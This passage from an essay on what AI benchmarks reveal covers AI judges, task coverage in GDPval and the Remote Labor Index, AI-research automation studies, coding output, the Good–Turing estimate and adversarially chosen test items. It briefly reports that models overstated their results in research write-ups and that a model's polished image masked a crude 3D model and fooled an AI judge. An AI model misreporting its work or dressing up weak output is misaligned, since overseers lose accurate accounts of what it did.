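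The evaluators also tried to replace themselves with an AI judge. They tuned it until it agreed with human verdicts on older models, then had it grade newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge could notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D model. If the test designers had insisted on automatic grading, they would have greatly overestimated AI on work it does badly.

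Both benchmarks still leave out many kinds of work. GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on talking to people, on unwritten know-how or on a company's private software. Its tasks come with complete instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, dealing directly with clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness but argue that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI can do a whole digital job by itself.

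### Research without an answer key

Research is harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Epoch AI set a narrower problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

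Neither study can distinguish a lasting barrier from a delay, because each covers one or two problems at a single date. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the problem. These models had already been exposed to the human method, which may explain part of their improvement. To compare successive models fairly, Epoch AI would need a new unpublished discovery each time.

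AI has made real discoveries in mathematics, so a general inability to come up with new ideas can't explain these failures. A program can check a proof at once, but testing a new training method takes expensive experiments, and someone has to judge whether a small gain matters. The failures, like the poor tests that models designed for METR, fit the suspicion that AI's record is best where checking is easy, though three small studies can't establish it.

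### More code, few more releases

Researchers can also avoid artificial tasks by looking at what companies and programmers produce. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match either.

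A gap like this could arise because writing code is only part of the work in a release. Suppose it is 36% of the work, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If AI makes people write code 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the work shrinks to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only 56% more.

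The shares are invented to fit, but they illustrate how a model could be excellent at the tested part of a job and add much less to the whole. How long the gap lasts depends on whether AI learns to do the other parts, which the study doesn't rule out. We can infer even less about AI's abilities from the weak growth in downloads, since people may not want that much more software.

### Kinds of task that nobody has met

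Even if researchers had a fair sample of tasks and AI succeeded at every kind in it, some of the world's work could belong to kinds that the sample missed. Researchers could use the Good–Turing estimate to work out roughly how much. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

The estimate uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once. In a random sample, the chance that the next item is of an unseen kind is roughly:

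P(next is a new kind) ≈ (kinds seen once)/(sample size)

If 120 kinds of task appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 tasks, the chance is 120/1,000, or 12%.

This works because each of the 1,000 tasks in a random sample was equally likely to come last. 120 of them are the only task of their kind in the sample, so any of those would have been a surprise if it had come last. So 12% is a good estimate of the chance that the next task will be a surprise.

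The algebra gives the same result. Let pᵢ be the share of all tasks that belong to kind i, and N the sample size. The chance that kind i turns up exactly once is Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives:

Expected (kinds seen once)/N = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The chance that the next task is of a new kind is, on average, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. This is almost the same sum, because the extra factor of 1 − pᵢ is close to 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add little to either sum because they have almost certainly turned up already.

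Unlike Laplace's rule, the estimate needs no prior probability. It implies that the record contains no direct evidence about the new kinds of task, not that AI will fail at them. If each task has a 12% chance of being a new kind, someone who drew ten more would have about a 72% chance of meeting at least one.

The estimate depends on how finely people divide tasks, just as the board games could count as one kind or five. It is 100% if every task is its own kind, because all 1,000 kinds then appear once, and zero if they are all grouped as "cognitive tasks".

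Benchmarks are more plainly not random samples. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations. Because no occupation appears exactly once, the formula gives a zero chance that the next task will come from a new occupation. But Patwardhan and colleagues chose those 44 occupations from a list of 831, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes another 83 tasks, which cover 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including purchasing managers and environmental scientists. The formula failed because GDPval's designers decided in advance which occupations to include and how many tasks to give each.

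Adding more tasks of the same sort wouldn't make the sample fairer. If designers exclude every task that involves a client, even a million tasks will include none of that kind, and the estimate won't reflect them. To get a fairer sample, researchers might pick random workers at random hours of the working day and record what each was doing. That would be slow and expensive, and nobody would know how to grade some of the tasks. But researchers could at least report what share of the working day those tasks take up.

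### Hard cases chosen on purpose

Optimists can reply that designers also bias their samples against AI. A test that every model passes can't distinguish good models from better ones, so designers look for tasks that models fail. Kwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often "adversarially selected" in this way, which makes AI look worse compared with people. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

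The effect can be large. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which implies roughly 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. Anyone who reads only the headline 13.4% will badly underestimate how often the model writes code a maintainer would accept.

Building a test from questions that current models fail can also exaggerate progress. A model that gets half its answers right by luck will miss some questions that it would get right on another try. If designers keep those questions, the next model will score higher even if it is no better. This can't explain the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, because its projects came from freelancers' past work.

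The two biases don't cancel out. Designers look for hard cases among the tasks they can grade, so their tests may understate how well AI does at gradable work while leaving out work they can't grade. A benchmark score could therefore be too low an estimate for gradable work and too high an estimate for the rest.

For the claim that AI will succeed at everything, though, a deliberate search for hard cases is better evidence than a random sample. A random sample of a thousand tasks would probably miss a kind that makes up one task in 100,000, but a designer who suspects that AI will fail at that kind can test it directly. Keynes's condition was that a test should have a real chance of contradicting the generalization, and adversarial tests have a much better chance than most. When models master one such test after another, that is a serious reason to expect them to master the next one that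 people can grade, but a much weaker reason to expect them to be good at tasks that are hard to grade, such as calming an angry customer.
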